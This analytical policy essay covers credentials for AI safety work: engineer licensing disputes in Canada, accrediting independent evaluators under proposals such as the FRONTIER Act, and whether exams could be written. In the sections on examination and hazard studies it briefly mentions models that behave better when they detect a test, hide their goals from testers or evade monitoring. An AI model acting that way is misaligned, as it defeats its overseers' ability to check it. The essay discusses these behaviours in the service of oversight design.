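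APEGA asked a court to stop two Alberta companies from using "software engineer" as a job title after they refused to change it. The companies were Jobber, which makes invoicing software, and the picture agency iStock. *Engineering regulators stand firm* (Snyder, 2024) reports that Jobber's chief executive threatened to move its headquarters out of the province, and that 30 executives and a lobby group wrote to the premier.

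APEGA lost in November 2023. The judge found that the employees were not practising engineering as Alberta law defined it, and that using the title "software engineer" in CVs and job advertisements did not mislead the public (Global News, *Alberta engineers file appeal on 'software engineer' decision*). Four weeks later, a new law let anyone in Alberta use the title. APEGA appealed the next day, but the appeal court declined to hear the case because the new law had settled it (Mondaq, *Eye On Regulation*, 2024).

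An AI safety engineer in Calgary may still need a licence to use that title. APEGA (2024) says Alberta's exemption covers only the words "software engineer", while Engineers Canada says it also covers similar phrases. Ontario has kept its restriction. In April 2024 a Toronto data company said the regulator had given it 15 days to remove the title from its website, and the attorney general's office told Snyder that it was not considering changing the law.

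### Objections to a licence for AI engineers

AI makes the timing of exams more awkward. The usual PE route requires about four years of work after the degree, so someone who graduated in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, would only recently have qualified. If examiners still took three years to update an exam, some of the questions could date from 2023.

A licence could also keep out capable people. Knight and Leveson noted that many competent software engineers had no computer science degree, and the same is true of people who came to AI from physics or mathematics. An easy test would do little for safety, but Knight and Leveson expected the pass mark to be low, because nobody would accept a test that excluded many people from a field short of staff.

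Companies might move work abroad to avoid licensing rules. There is no evidence of this from Texas, but Jobber's threat to leave Alberta may have helped change the law there, even though the company stayed. AI research is easier to relocate than bridge construction. Companies would gain less by moving if the law also covered models built abroad.

The ACM's worry about false reassurance also applies to buyers of AI. A hospital that sees a licensed engineer's signature on a triage model may skip its own trial with nurses to save money. The signature can't replace the trial, because nurses catch the model's mistakes more often at some hospitals than at others.

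Members of a profession can use entry requirements to limit competition. Even Parnas, who supports licensing, concedes that the line between protecting the public and protecting the profession can be fuzzy. Large companies could also gain control of the rules, since they employ many of the people with enough experience to write them. These experts might sincerely define good practice as whatever their employers already do. If courts judged malpractice by custom, that definition would protect those employers.

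Fixed costs would favour large companies too. Suppose insurance cost $50,000 a year for each licensed engineer. A start-up with five of them and a budget of $1 million would spend a quarter of it on premiums, while the cost would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions.

*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) compares nine policies, including licensing or certifying developers. Hadley concludes that the history of software licensing does "not suggest a promising outcome for licensure of AI developers". Individual developers usually have little influence over their employers, and investigators can rarely trace a failure to one person. Hadley is no more hopeful about certification, partly because people who work in data science are still defining their field.

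Professional codes may not change engineers' decisions much either. Hadley cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which students and professionals responded to 11 ethical dilemmas about software. Reading the ACM's code of ethics first made no difference to their answers. But nobody in the experiment could lose a licence for a bad answer, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a code that a board enforced.

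Hadley's verdict on licensing relies heavily on Texas and the NCEES examination, so it adds little independent evidence. The review also describes a narrower proposal from Mittelstadt to license or certify developers of high-risk or public-sector tools, such as facial recognition for the police. Regulators would then have fewer people to license and could explain the rule's purpose more easily.

### Safety work that isn't engineering

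In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that defining the field as engineering adds nothing to this if "engineering" only means trying to prevent harm, and excludes too much if it means using the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis, because some research uses other methods.

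The excluded research would include arguments about whether very capable AI systems would try to gain resources whatever their goals, and philosophical work on what it means to align a system with human values. It would also include proposals for governing AI, such as requiring a licence to train models with large amounts of computing power. None of this resembles a failure mode and effects analysis, but some of it may prevent more harm than any single hazard analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much technical work, such as testing models under changed conditions, counts as safety engineering. The boundary concerns them because it affects which research gets priority and which experts governments consult.

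A licence for people who build AI products wouldn't stop philosophers or policy researchers from working, just as medical ethicists work without a medical licence. The objection is therefore stronger against calling licensed engineers the whole AI safety profession than against licensing them. A board made up only of engineers might test candidates on how to measure a triage model's errors but never ask how much longer other patients should wait so that the model misses fewer strokes. The same could happen in a university department that taught AI safety only as engineering.

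### The defenders' reply

People still call for a profession. In September 2026 the deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, said the AI industry needed to "professionalise" so that the public could trust its products (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). A profession doesn't need licensing, but those who want it argue that the United States never gave it a fair trial. IEEE-USA InSight's *Get Software Right* says the country "all but ignored, and then abandoned" licences for software engineers. Supporters attribute the result more to exemptions and weak enforcement than to any fault in licensing itself. Hadley also blames both, along with a lack of interest outside Texas.

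Few software engineers took the licensing examination, probably because most could do the same job without a licence and had little reason to prepare. Licensing rates in other fields largely fit this explanation. According to Knight and Leveson, about 40 per cent of American civil engineers were licensed professional engineers (PEs) in 2001, compared with 10 per cent of electrical engineers. States often require a PE to authorise designs for roads and buildings, but seldom for electronics.

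But defenders of licensing can't show that a compulsory licence would have made software safer, because the American states didn't enforce one. Stronger enforcement would have made some of the problems worse. A multiple-choice test that fails to measure skill does little damage when 81 people take it, but if everyone who wrote pacemaker software had to pass it, it could exclude good engineers and give weak ones a credential that hospitals trust.

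Canada is harder for defenders of licensing to explain, because its rules generally cover company employees and its regulators pursue offenders. The regulators still spent years in court over names, and neither the Newfoundland nor the Alberta case was about whether anyone's software was dangerous. Alberta rewrote its law when employers objected.

American exemptions survive for a similar reason. NSPE has long asked states to remove them, but employers benefit from them. A licensing law for AI would affect companies with far more money than Jobber, and they could keep lobbying for exemptions after it passed. Ontario has so far resisted such pressure over a job title, but a rule that let an engineer block the release of a profitable model would cost companies much more than a change of title.

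## The case for accrediting evaluators and systems instead of engineers

Licensing engineers puts the safety check inside the company that profits from a release. Some people would instead let anyone build an AI system but require an independent, credentialed tester to evaluate it. Regulators would then not have to decide which programmers count as engineers, a question Canada has struggled with for years. They would still have to decide which systems need testing and who is qualified to test them.

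The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues by analogy with other industries. Drug companies can't approve their own medicines, and outside auditors check the books of public companies. AI safety claims, according to the memo, still rest on tests run by the developer or by testers the developer chose. The memo's comparison with crash tests is looser, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and independent crash tests are additional.

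### Testing and deciding in FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of commercial cloud services that US agencies want to use. According to FAS, an accredited assessor tests the service and reports how well it meets federal standards, but can't approve it. An agency official then decides whether to accept the risk, which doesn't require knowing how to break into the service.

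An accredited tester would run the hospital's triage assistant on patient records, which an auditor of AI management normally wouldn't do, and the people who trained the model wouldn't need a licence. The tester might report that the model misses heart attacks more often in women than in men. A health official would then decide whether that was acceptable, given how many urgent patients nurses miss without the model. This fits the principle that engineers can measure a risk but can't decide alone whether it is tolerable.

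However, the cloud company normally hires and pays its assessor, so an assessor known for harsh reports may lose customers, even though somebody else makes the final decision. The 2026 proposals for AI deal with this problem in very different ways.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In their clearinghouse memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay the clearinghouse a fee, which would fund the auditors. The clearinghouse would also choose the auditor for each audit so companies couldn't pick their own.

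Suppose two firms audit 100 similar AI models (the figures are invented). The strict firm finds a serious fault in 30 per cent of the models it audits, and the lenient firm in 5 per cent. If developers choose their auditor and 90 of the models go to the lenient firm, the two firms together find seven or eight faulty models. If the clearinghouse gives each firm 50 models, they find 17 or 18. Assigning the audits more than doubles the number of faulty models found, without either firm getting better at auditing, and it keeps the strict firm in business.

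Because the fee is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad report has good reason to stay out. The scheme would work better if a law or large customers required an audit from the clearinghouse.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. A president who wanted friendlier audits could try to change who ran it or what its standards covered. Small federal offices can get new priorities quickly, as NIST's AI testing centre has in its short history.

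### Research centres and "trusted partners"

FAS has also published a memo about the classified tests in Executive Order 14409. The order directs several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models exceed a threshold, and the government asks their developers for up to 30 days' access before the models are released to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

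The memo's objection is that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The agency could delay a harmless product by wrongly designating it, or miss a dangerous model, which may then reach users without safeguards. Developers can't see the benchmarks or check that their competitors receive the same treatment, so they have less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

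FAS proposes that the Defense Department assign the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. One candidate is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which also runs a programme in AI engineering. The centre would test the model on isolated computers and report each threshold as exceeded, not exceeded or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision, as the agency official does in FedRAMP.

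The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each would cost about $700,000 to $3.3 million after the first year. A leading AI company's models could justify that expense, but a small supplier of triage software could not pay it. The work would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff a year, less than 1 per cent of the staffing Congress allows the Defense Department's centres.

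AI companies couldn't easily buy influence over these centres, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work. But the centres would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the arrangement would protect their results much better from developers than from the government. FAS concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but prefers them to an agency that checks its own decisions. It doesn't think NIST's CAISI could do the evaluations, because CAISI's budget is too small to produce enough of them within 30 days.

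The trusted partners need a different kind of credential, since they use the models instead of testing them. The executive order doesn't define who qualifies. FAS wants NIST to publish criteria after taking public comments. A partner would have to keep the model secure, log its use and explain what early access would do for critical infrastructure. A company that buys from or sells to the developer could still qualify, but that relationship couldn't be the reason for choosing it.

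In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, set up an industry partnership without publishing clear membership criteria, and the first members were mostly large cloud, telecoms and security companies. CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. With published criteria, a hospital network could see what it lacked and fix it. NIST would need about $2.5 million to write accreditation criteria. Unlike the AI RMF, they would include something close to a pass mark.

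### California registers its auditors

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), examines SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The law lets leading developers design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose these, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. The report presents this as a response to a dilemma, because legislating early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws, but it can do so only if someone can check the companies' claims. The report concludes that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

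California took a step in that direction on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that one creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, while the other sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The second law also requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

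California will therefore restrict who may audit an AI company for legal compliance, but not who may build its models. This kind of registration is closer to a licence than to a voluntary certificate, though it does little for safety unless the state rejects weak applicants. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they create separate Californian rules while national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported them. Illinois has instead placed the requirement on developers, with a law signed in July that makes major ones get an independent audit every year.

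### What the federal bills require of evaluators

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. By September it had not moved beyond two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of check. The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if, over three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The auditor wouldn't need a licence, only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who know about the safety of such models.

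Under the second check, developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. This would address a weakness of management audits, which a company can pass by carefully following a poor rule.

An organisation applying for this licence would send a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce a plan setting out its methods, how it would keep them up to date and its staff's technical qualifications. It would also have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. The under secretary would revoke the licence if the organisation lost that independence, seriously departed from its plan or used methods that had become obsolete. The organisation would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be too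 dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Few certificates for engineers have a similar rule on obsolete methods. TÜV Rheinland's renewed certificate, for example, lasts ten years.

The evaluator would report at least every six months, and its lead assessor would sign a statement that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. As in FedRAMP, the evaluator would test the system but not decide whether it could be used.

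Unlike FedRAMP, though, the act would require evaluators to assess whether a company's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Two competent evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a small chance of such an incident.

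Licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, one disaster could bankrupt an evaluator, and few organisations would take the work. But immunity also removes the fear of malpractice claims, which Sharma relies on to keep professionals careful. A negligent evaluator would mainly risk losing its licence.

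Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, includes no licence that an evaluator could lose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and, as under the FRONTIER Act, report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete under these rules by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

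Even with a damning report, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The draft also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which the company asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access to models. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

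The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft that the advocacy group published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. In September, the institute and 19 other organisations had asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of the companies, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). OpenAI also wants Congress to adopt common protocols for independent assessment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because almost everyone in this debate now supports outside evaluation, much of the argument is about who decides whether an evaluator is good enough.

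| Scheme | Who approves the evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | An accreditation body | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through a fee |
| Research centres | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | The Defense Department |
| FRONTIER Act, second check | The Department of Commerce | The developer | The developer |
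| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator certifies itself | The developer | The developer |

A ban on paying by result, which the FRONTIER Act also applies to its yearly audits, doesn't make an evaluator independent, because an evaluator on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the risk of losing its licence would give the evaluator a reason not to soften its report. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) nevertheless finds that the act lacks truly independent verification.

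The federal and state schemes may also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of the Act's targets.

### Who checks the evaluators

Supporters of this view often compare AI audits with financial audits, but financial auditors are themselves licensed. The accountant who signs an American company's audit has passed examinations and can lose the right to practise. Accrediting evaluators instead of engineers may therefore only move the argument about credentials to the evaluators.

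The FRONTIER Act requires applicants for a licence to describe their staff's technical qualifications, but it doesn't name a degree, an examination or a body of knowledge. The under secretary would have to decide whether, for instance, three years of attacking chatbots qualifies someone to judge a company's defences against biological weapons. A licensing board for engineers would face much the same decision. The under secretary's office might also be weak. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

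Britain has gone further in treating evaluators as a profession, so a policy that began with the quality of AI systems now also concerns the training of people. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for independent testing and auditing, proposes steps towards a profession of assurance specialists, including a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills they need.

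Training evaluators can take a lot of work. CMMC assessors need their own examinations, and FAS credits the Software Engineering Institute with helping train more than 160,000 defence contracting staff in connection with that scheme.

People who would accredit evaluators can reply that their approach raises the same question about fewer people. The whole programme in the research-centre memo needs at most 58 staff, far fewer than a licence for everyone who trains models would cover. An evaluating organisation can also combine specialists, so no single person has to understand statistics, cyberattacks and hospitals.

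It may also be easier to test an evaluator than an engineer. Accreditors already test laboratories by sending them samples whose contents the accreditors know. An accreditor of AI evaluators could build ten models with hidden faults, such as a triage model that ranks women's heart attacks too low, and give them to each applicant. This would test the work itself, somewhat as an examiner does by cutting open a weld, and a firm that found eight of the faults would have given better evidence of its skill than a multiple-choice examination could. However, the accreditor can plant only faults that it can imagine, so a firm that finds them may still miss a new kind.

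The reply is weaker on timing. An evaluator who arrives after training can measure what a model does, but may not be able to find out why the developer left out certain data or ignored a warning. Germer wants developers to keep records as they work, and warns that oversight begins too late without those records. Some harm also happens before release. For example, a test on launch day couldn't have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by covering models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to FAS. They would see problems sooner, but working beside the developers every day may make it harder for them to stay independent.

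The pool of potential evaluators is also small. One of Ziosi's co-authors on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Strict rules against ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, while loose rules would let them assess their former colleagues. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers up to a year to hire a licensed evaluator, starting when the first evaluator with room for a client got its licence. If the under secretary set the standard so high that nobody met it, the requirement would never take effect.

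## Whether there is enough settled knowledge to examine people on

Examiners need questions whose answers most experts accept. They can already draw such questions from hazard analysis, safety cases and incident investigation. They can also draw them from model testing and monitoring, but the right answers there change from year to year. Nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable general model pursues the goals its developers intended, so examiners would have no correct answer to mark against.

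### Sorting the subjects

The older methods have handbooks, courses and decades of use in industries such as aviation. Incident investigators use CAST, a close relative of STPA, to work out why controls failed, with the same kind of control diagram. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes that investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. An examiner could give candidates the file on a patient whom the hospital's triage assistant ranked too low, and ask what information the nurse lacked.

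Experts agree on how to do this work, but they don't always get the same result. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to an imaginary AI company. They warn that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards, which they consider normal for qualitative methods. Rismani and colleagues, who wrote the PHASE guideline, suggest that several analysts do the work and compare their lists. An examiner would therefore have to accept several good answers to one question. American engineering examiners gave up that kind of marking after legal challenges.

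Model evaluation changes much faster. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tests them on tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it needed longer ones as models improved. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that an update in 2026 added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. A candidate's knowledge of the old test would now be out of date, though not their understanding of why a test needs tasks that the best models fail. Monitoring has a similar problem. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company upgrades its model, its alarms are still set for the old model's behaviour.

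Testing can't yet establish what a model's goals are. If a valve works in all of 1,000 independent trials, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about three times in 1,000 under the same conditions. The same calculation doesn't work for a model that might recognise a test and behave better during it, because engineers need to know how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, use STPA to list ways in which people could lose control of an AI system, but they leave out alignment, or whether the system's goals match human intentions. They call the use of their framework on AI at least as capable as humans an open question, on which there can be no evidence yet. An examiner could still ask candidates to find the flaw in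 a safety case that relies on good behaviour in tests.

### What the studies measured

Much of the early research on safety methods for AI collected opinions. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced two methods from safety engineering, failure mode and effects analysis and system theoretic process analysis, spending about five minutes explaining each and ten discussing it. The interviewees strongly agreed that such methods would give their work a useful structure. But none of them had expertise in safety engineering, and only two worked as engineers, so their approval is weak evidence of how well the methods work.

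One research scientist thought it very hard to divide a large model into separate functions, which FMEA requires. Others asked how FMEA or STPA could be applied to a model with no fixed use. A product manager said that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". People were interested in trying STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of its benefits. Martelaro and colleagues concluded from an earlier study with eight participants that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

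In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried the methods themselves on software that generates pictures from text. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models, and carried out an FMEA and an STPA on each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and using it to make art. The lead researcher spent about 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses. They found more than 50 possible failures and hazards. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, and the software would then serve artists from those groups badly. Both methods revealed this problem. STPA also revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late.

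The quality of a list of 50 hazards is hard to judge. Some may never happen, and a group of experienced developers might have quickly thought of most of them. The researchers compared their list with published work but not with the results of another team using a different method. They concede that full validation is difficult because they were predicting failures that had not occurred. The three case studies behind the PHASE guideline have the same limitation. For one of them, an adaptive system for injecting insulin, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. Students on a graduate course later tried out the guideline, which helped improve it, but nobody measured whether patients were safer.

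Work on the most advanced AI has also concentrated on finding hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case and found causes of harm that the sketch didn't cover. The sketch was never meant to be complete, so it was easy to improve on.

Carlucci and colleagues studied an AI agent that writes code inside its developer's own systems. Without access to a real company, they reconstructed a typical one from public documents. They drew about 50 points about missing or inconsistent controls from the published safety frameworks. For instance, the documents gave someone authority to widen a model's use but named nobody with authority to narrow it. They also looked for harm that could build up through ordinary work. For example, human reviewers often see the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and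 may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

These findings are useful because a company could check them in an afternoon, but the researchers have not confirmed that any of the hazards exist. A real company may have someone who can narrow a model's use but not have published that fact. The method they used to study ordinary work also assumes that everyone is doing their best, which they acknowledge would not hold if an agent deliberately tried to evade monitoring.

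None of these studies measured whether an AI system caused less harm after the analysis. The closest evidence is still Google's pilot of STPA, and its figure of four preventable incidents is a hindsight estimate about an online service. Engineers can apply the methods to AI and find problems worth checking, but no one has tested whether doing so makes the systems safer, or whether people who pass an examination in the methods would apply them better than those who fail.

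### The case against using the old methods

Some engineers, including Rueß and Burton, doubt that the older knowledge applies to learned systems at all, partly because these systems have no complete specification. Terrier (2023) explains in *No Trust without regulation!* that without a specification, a reviewer can't check a neural network line by line against what it is supposed to do. In a conventional program, an engineer can justify any value by pointing to the requirement it came from, but a neural network's settings generally can't be traced back to requirements.

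Engineers can sometimes work around this by limiting what the model does, or by adding a conventional controller that takes over when a monitor detects danger. Rueß and Burton accept that such measures work for a small class of systems, but not for systems that learn and act independently, which are the main reason for using AI.

They propose to manage uncertainty instead of requiring fully predictable behaviour. Engineers would measure how uncertain each part of the system is and reduce the total to an acceptable level. The system would also use these measurements while it runs. For example, an automatic braking system that cannot locate another car precisely would gather more information before acting. Engineers would still verify the predictable parts in the traditional way, and they would combine the evidence in a safety case and state how much confidence it supports. The hospital's prediction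 sets work on the same principle.

This is a sensible programme, but it isn't yet a body of knowledge. Rueß and Burton admit that their account is at times "rather sketchy and speculative". They also recognise that some dangerous conditions are unknown until the system meets them, and a model may be confident and wrong in those conditions. Terrier describes the engineering of dependable AI as "still in its infancy", but thinks engineers could adapt existing methods fairly quickly. Certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend mathematical verification of programs, which three computer scientists wrote in 1979 was "bound to fail". Terrier also reports that formal methods have demonstrated the safe operating conditions of an AI system that deals with broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. A narrow job like that is far easier to specify than a good answer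 from a chatbot.

The objection applies most strongly to methods that check whether software meets its specification. Hazard analysis depends less on those methods, because many hazards come from the people, rules and information around a model. An engineer doesn't need to understand any of the network's settings to discover that nobody tells the nurse when patients are ranked wrongly. An AI examination therefore couldn't copy all of an examination for conventional software, but it could keep a substantial part.

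### How quickly an examination would date

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already found about the same pace in METR's update from earlier that year. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and counts a model as able to do tasks that it completes half the time. If this pace continued for two years, the length would grow about a hundredfold, from eight hours to 20 working weeks, for example. An examination answer that relied on a person checking everything an agent does might be reasonable at first but absurd two years later.

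Progress may be slower in other areas. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that it may not extend to tasks without such checks. An emergency department often can't tell for days whether it ranked a patient correctly. Exam questions about medical AI may therefore stay current longer than questions about coding agents.

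The table gives a rough forecast for an examination written today.

| Subject | Still useful in two years? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards in a control diagram | Yes | Hospitals and companies change more slowly than models |
| Criticising a safety case | Yes | A gap in an argument is still a gap |
| Investigating an incident | Yes | The questions are the same for old and new systems |
| Sample sizes, calibration and independence | Yes | The mathematics doesn't change |
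| Designing tests for a model | Partly | The principles last longer than the tasks and scores |
| Monitoring AI agents | Partly | Each new model may need new alarms and limits |
| What current models can and can't do | No | Some answers would be wrong within months |
| Showing that a model has the intended goals | Unknown | There is no accepted method to examine |

Even the lasting subjects may need new kinds of exam questions. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest and sort hazardous scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and finds dangers such as a tool emailing its report before anyone has fixed its errors. If software can produce a decent list of hazards, an examiner learns little by asking a candidate to write one. It would be better to give candidates an AI-written list and ask what is missing.

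Other fast-moving fields require people to renew their credentials. The American Board of Internal Medicine lets doctors answer a series of questions every quarter over five years instead of taking a long examination every ten years. In computer security, holders of the CISSP certificate can renew it every three years with 120 credits of continuing education instead of retaking the examination. At the pace METR currently measures, the tasks that AI can complete would become about a thousand times longer in those three years.

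The quarterly questions are the better model for AI, because they test whether people have kept up and let examiners replace old material quickly. An AI safety certificate could combine one demanding examination on the lasting subjects with short, regular tests on the rest. A licence could work the same way, but only if the law let examiners decide what to test.

### A test of the examination

Supporters and opponents could settle much of this argument with two experiments. In the first, 20 experts would separately mark the same 50 hazard analyses and safety cases. If they mostly agreed on which ones should pass, there would be enough settled knowledge to examine people on. If the results depended on who did the marking, there wouldn't be, even if the field had many handbooks.

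The second experiment would test whether the knowledge is useful. Researchers would ask engineers who had passed the examination and similar engineers who had failed it to look for hidden faults in the same AI systems. Some faults should lie outside the model, such as a screen that refreshes too slowly. The examination would be worth having if those who passed found many more of the serious faults. If they did no better, nobody should require it, even if every expert agreed on the answers.

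Counting real incidents would be more convincing but much harder. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one AI product in ten has a serious incident in its first year and that employing a certified engineer halves that rate. Researchers would need about 435 products with such an engineer and 435 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That might be possible for medical software but not for the few companies that build the most advanced models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* proposes a smaller trial for those companies, in which one or two people would apply STPA to a single threat. The company would compare their findings with the hazards it already knew about and record the cost. The trial would show whether STPA finds serious hazards the company had missed, but not whether it prevents incidents.

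There is probably enough agreed knowledge now to write a fair examination on products like the triage assistant, though the examination's value is unproven. It would be premature to certify that someone can show a highly capable general model to be safe. Even an excellent result in the second experiment wouldn't justify such a certificate, because researchers don't know how to plant a realistic case of a model that hides its goals from everyone who tests it.

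## Whether a credential would change decisions inside AI companies

An engineer could pass every examination in hazard analysis and still be unable to stop an employer from releasing a dangerous product. Supporters of licensing, such as Sharma, want to prevent this by requiring a licensed engineer's signature. Suppose again that a triage model misses heart attacks more often in women than in men, and that a manager wants it on sale by Friday. If the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the release, the engineer can refuse, and the company has to fix the model or wait. An engineer who approves it under pressure risks losing the right to practise.

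Several things have to be true for this to work, and few of them are true of AI in the United States.

| What a veto needs | Public buildings | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires a licensed engineer's approval | Often | No |
| The engineer directs the work and sees the evidence | A condition of signing | Up to the company |
| An engineer who approves bad work can lose the licence | Yes | There is no licence to lose |
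| The company can't easily find another signature | A replacement must take charge of the work | Managers choose who approves |

Even with a strong law, the arrangement can fail if an engineer never sees the separate results for women, because the engineer can't refuse over results they haven't seen.

### What licensing did to engineers' pay

Economists have mostly studied licensing through pay, hours and prices, which are easier to count than refusals. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) scored each state's rules on education, experience and examinations, and compared the scores with about 7.2 million survey observations of civil, electrical and industrial engineers from 2001 to 2012. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2 per cent more an hour. After adjusting for age, schooling, experience and lasting differences between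 states, the gap fell below 1 per cent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results for working hours were similar.

Hur and colleagues conclude that the regulation of engineers is "too diffuse" to affect either. State laws cover most engineers, but few need a licence. In 2012, 31 per cent of civil engineers held one, compared with 9 per cent of electrical and industrial engineers. The reason goes back to the first licensing laws. Wyoming passed one in 1907, when its engineers were worried about untrained water speculators who called themselves engineers. As other states followed, employers largely opposed strict rules, but they would accept licensing if they could still use unlicensed people for most tasks. The exemptions for manufacturers' employees still let them do this.

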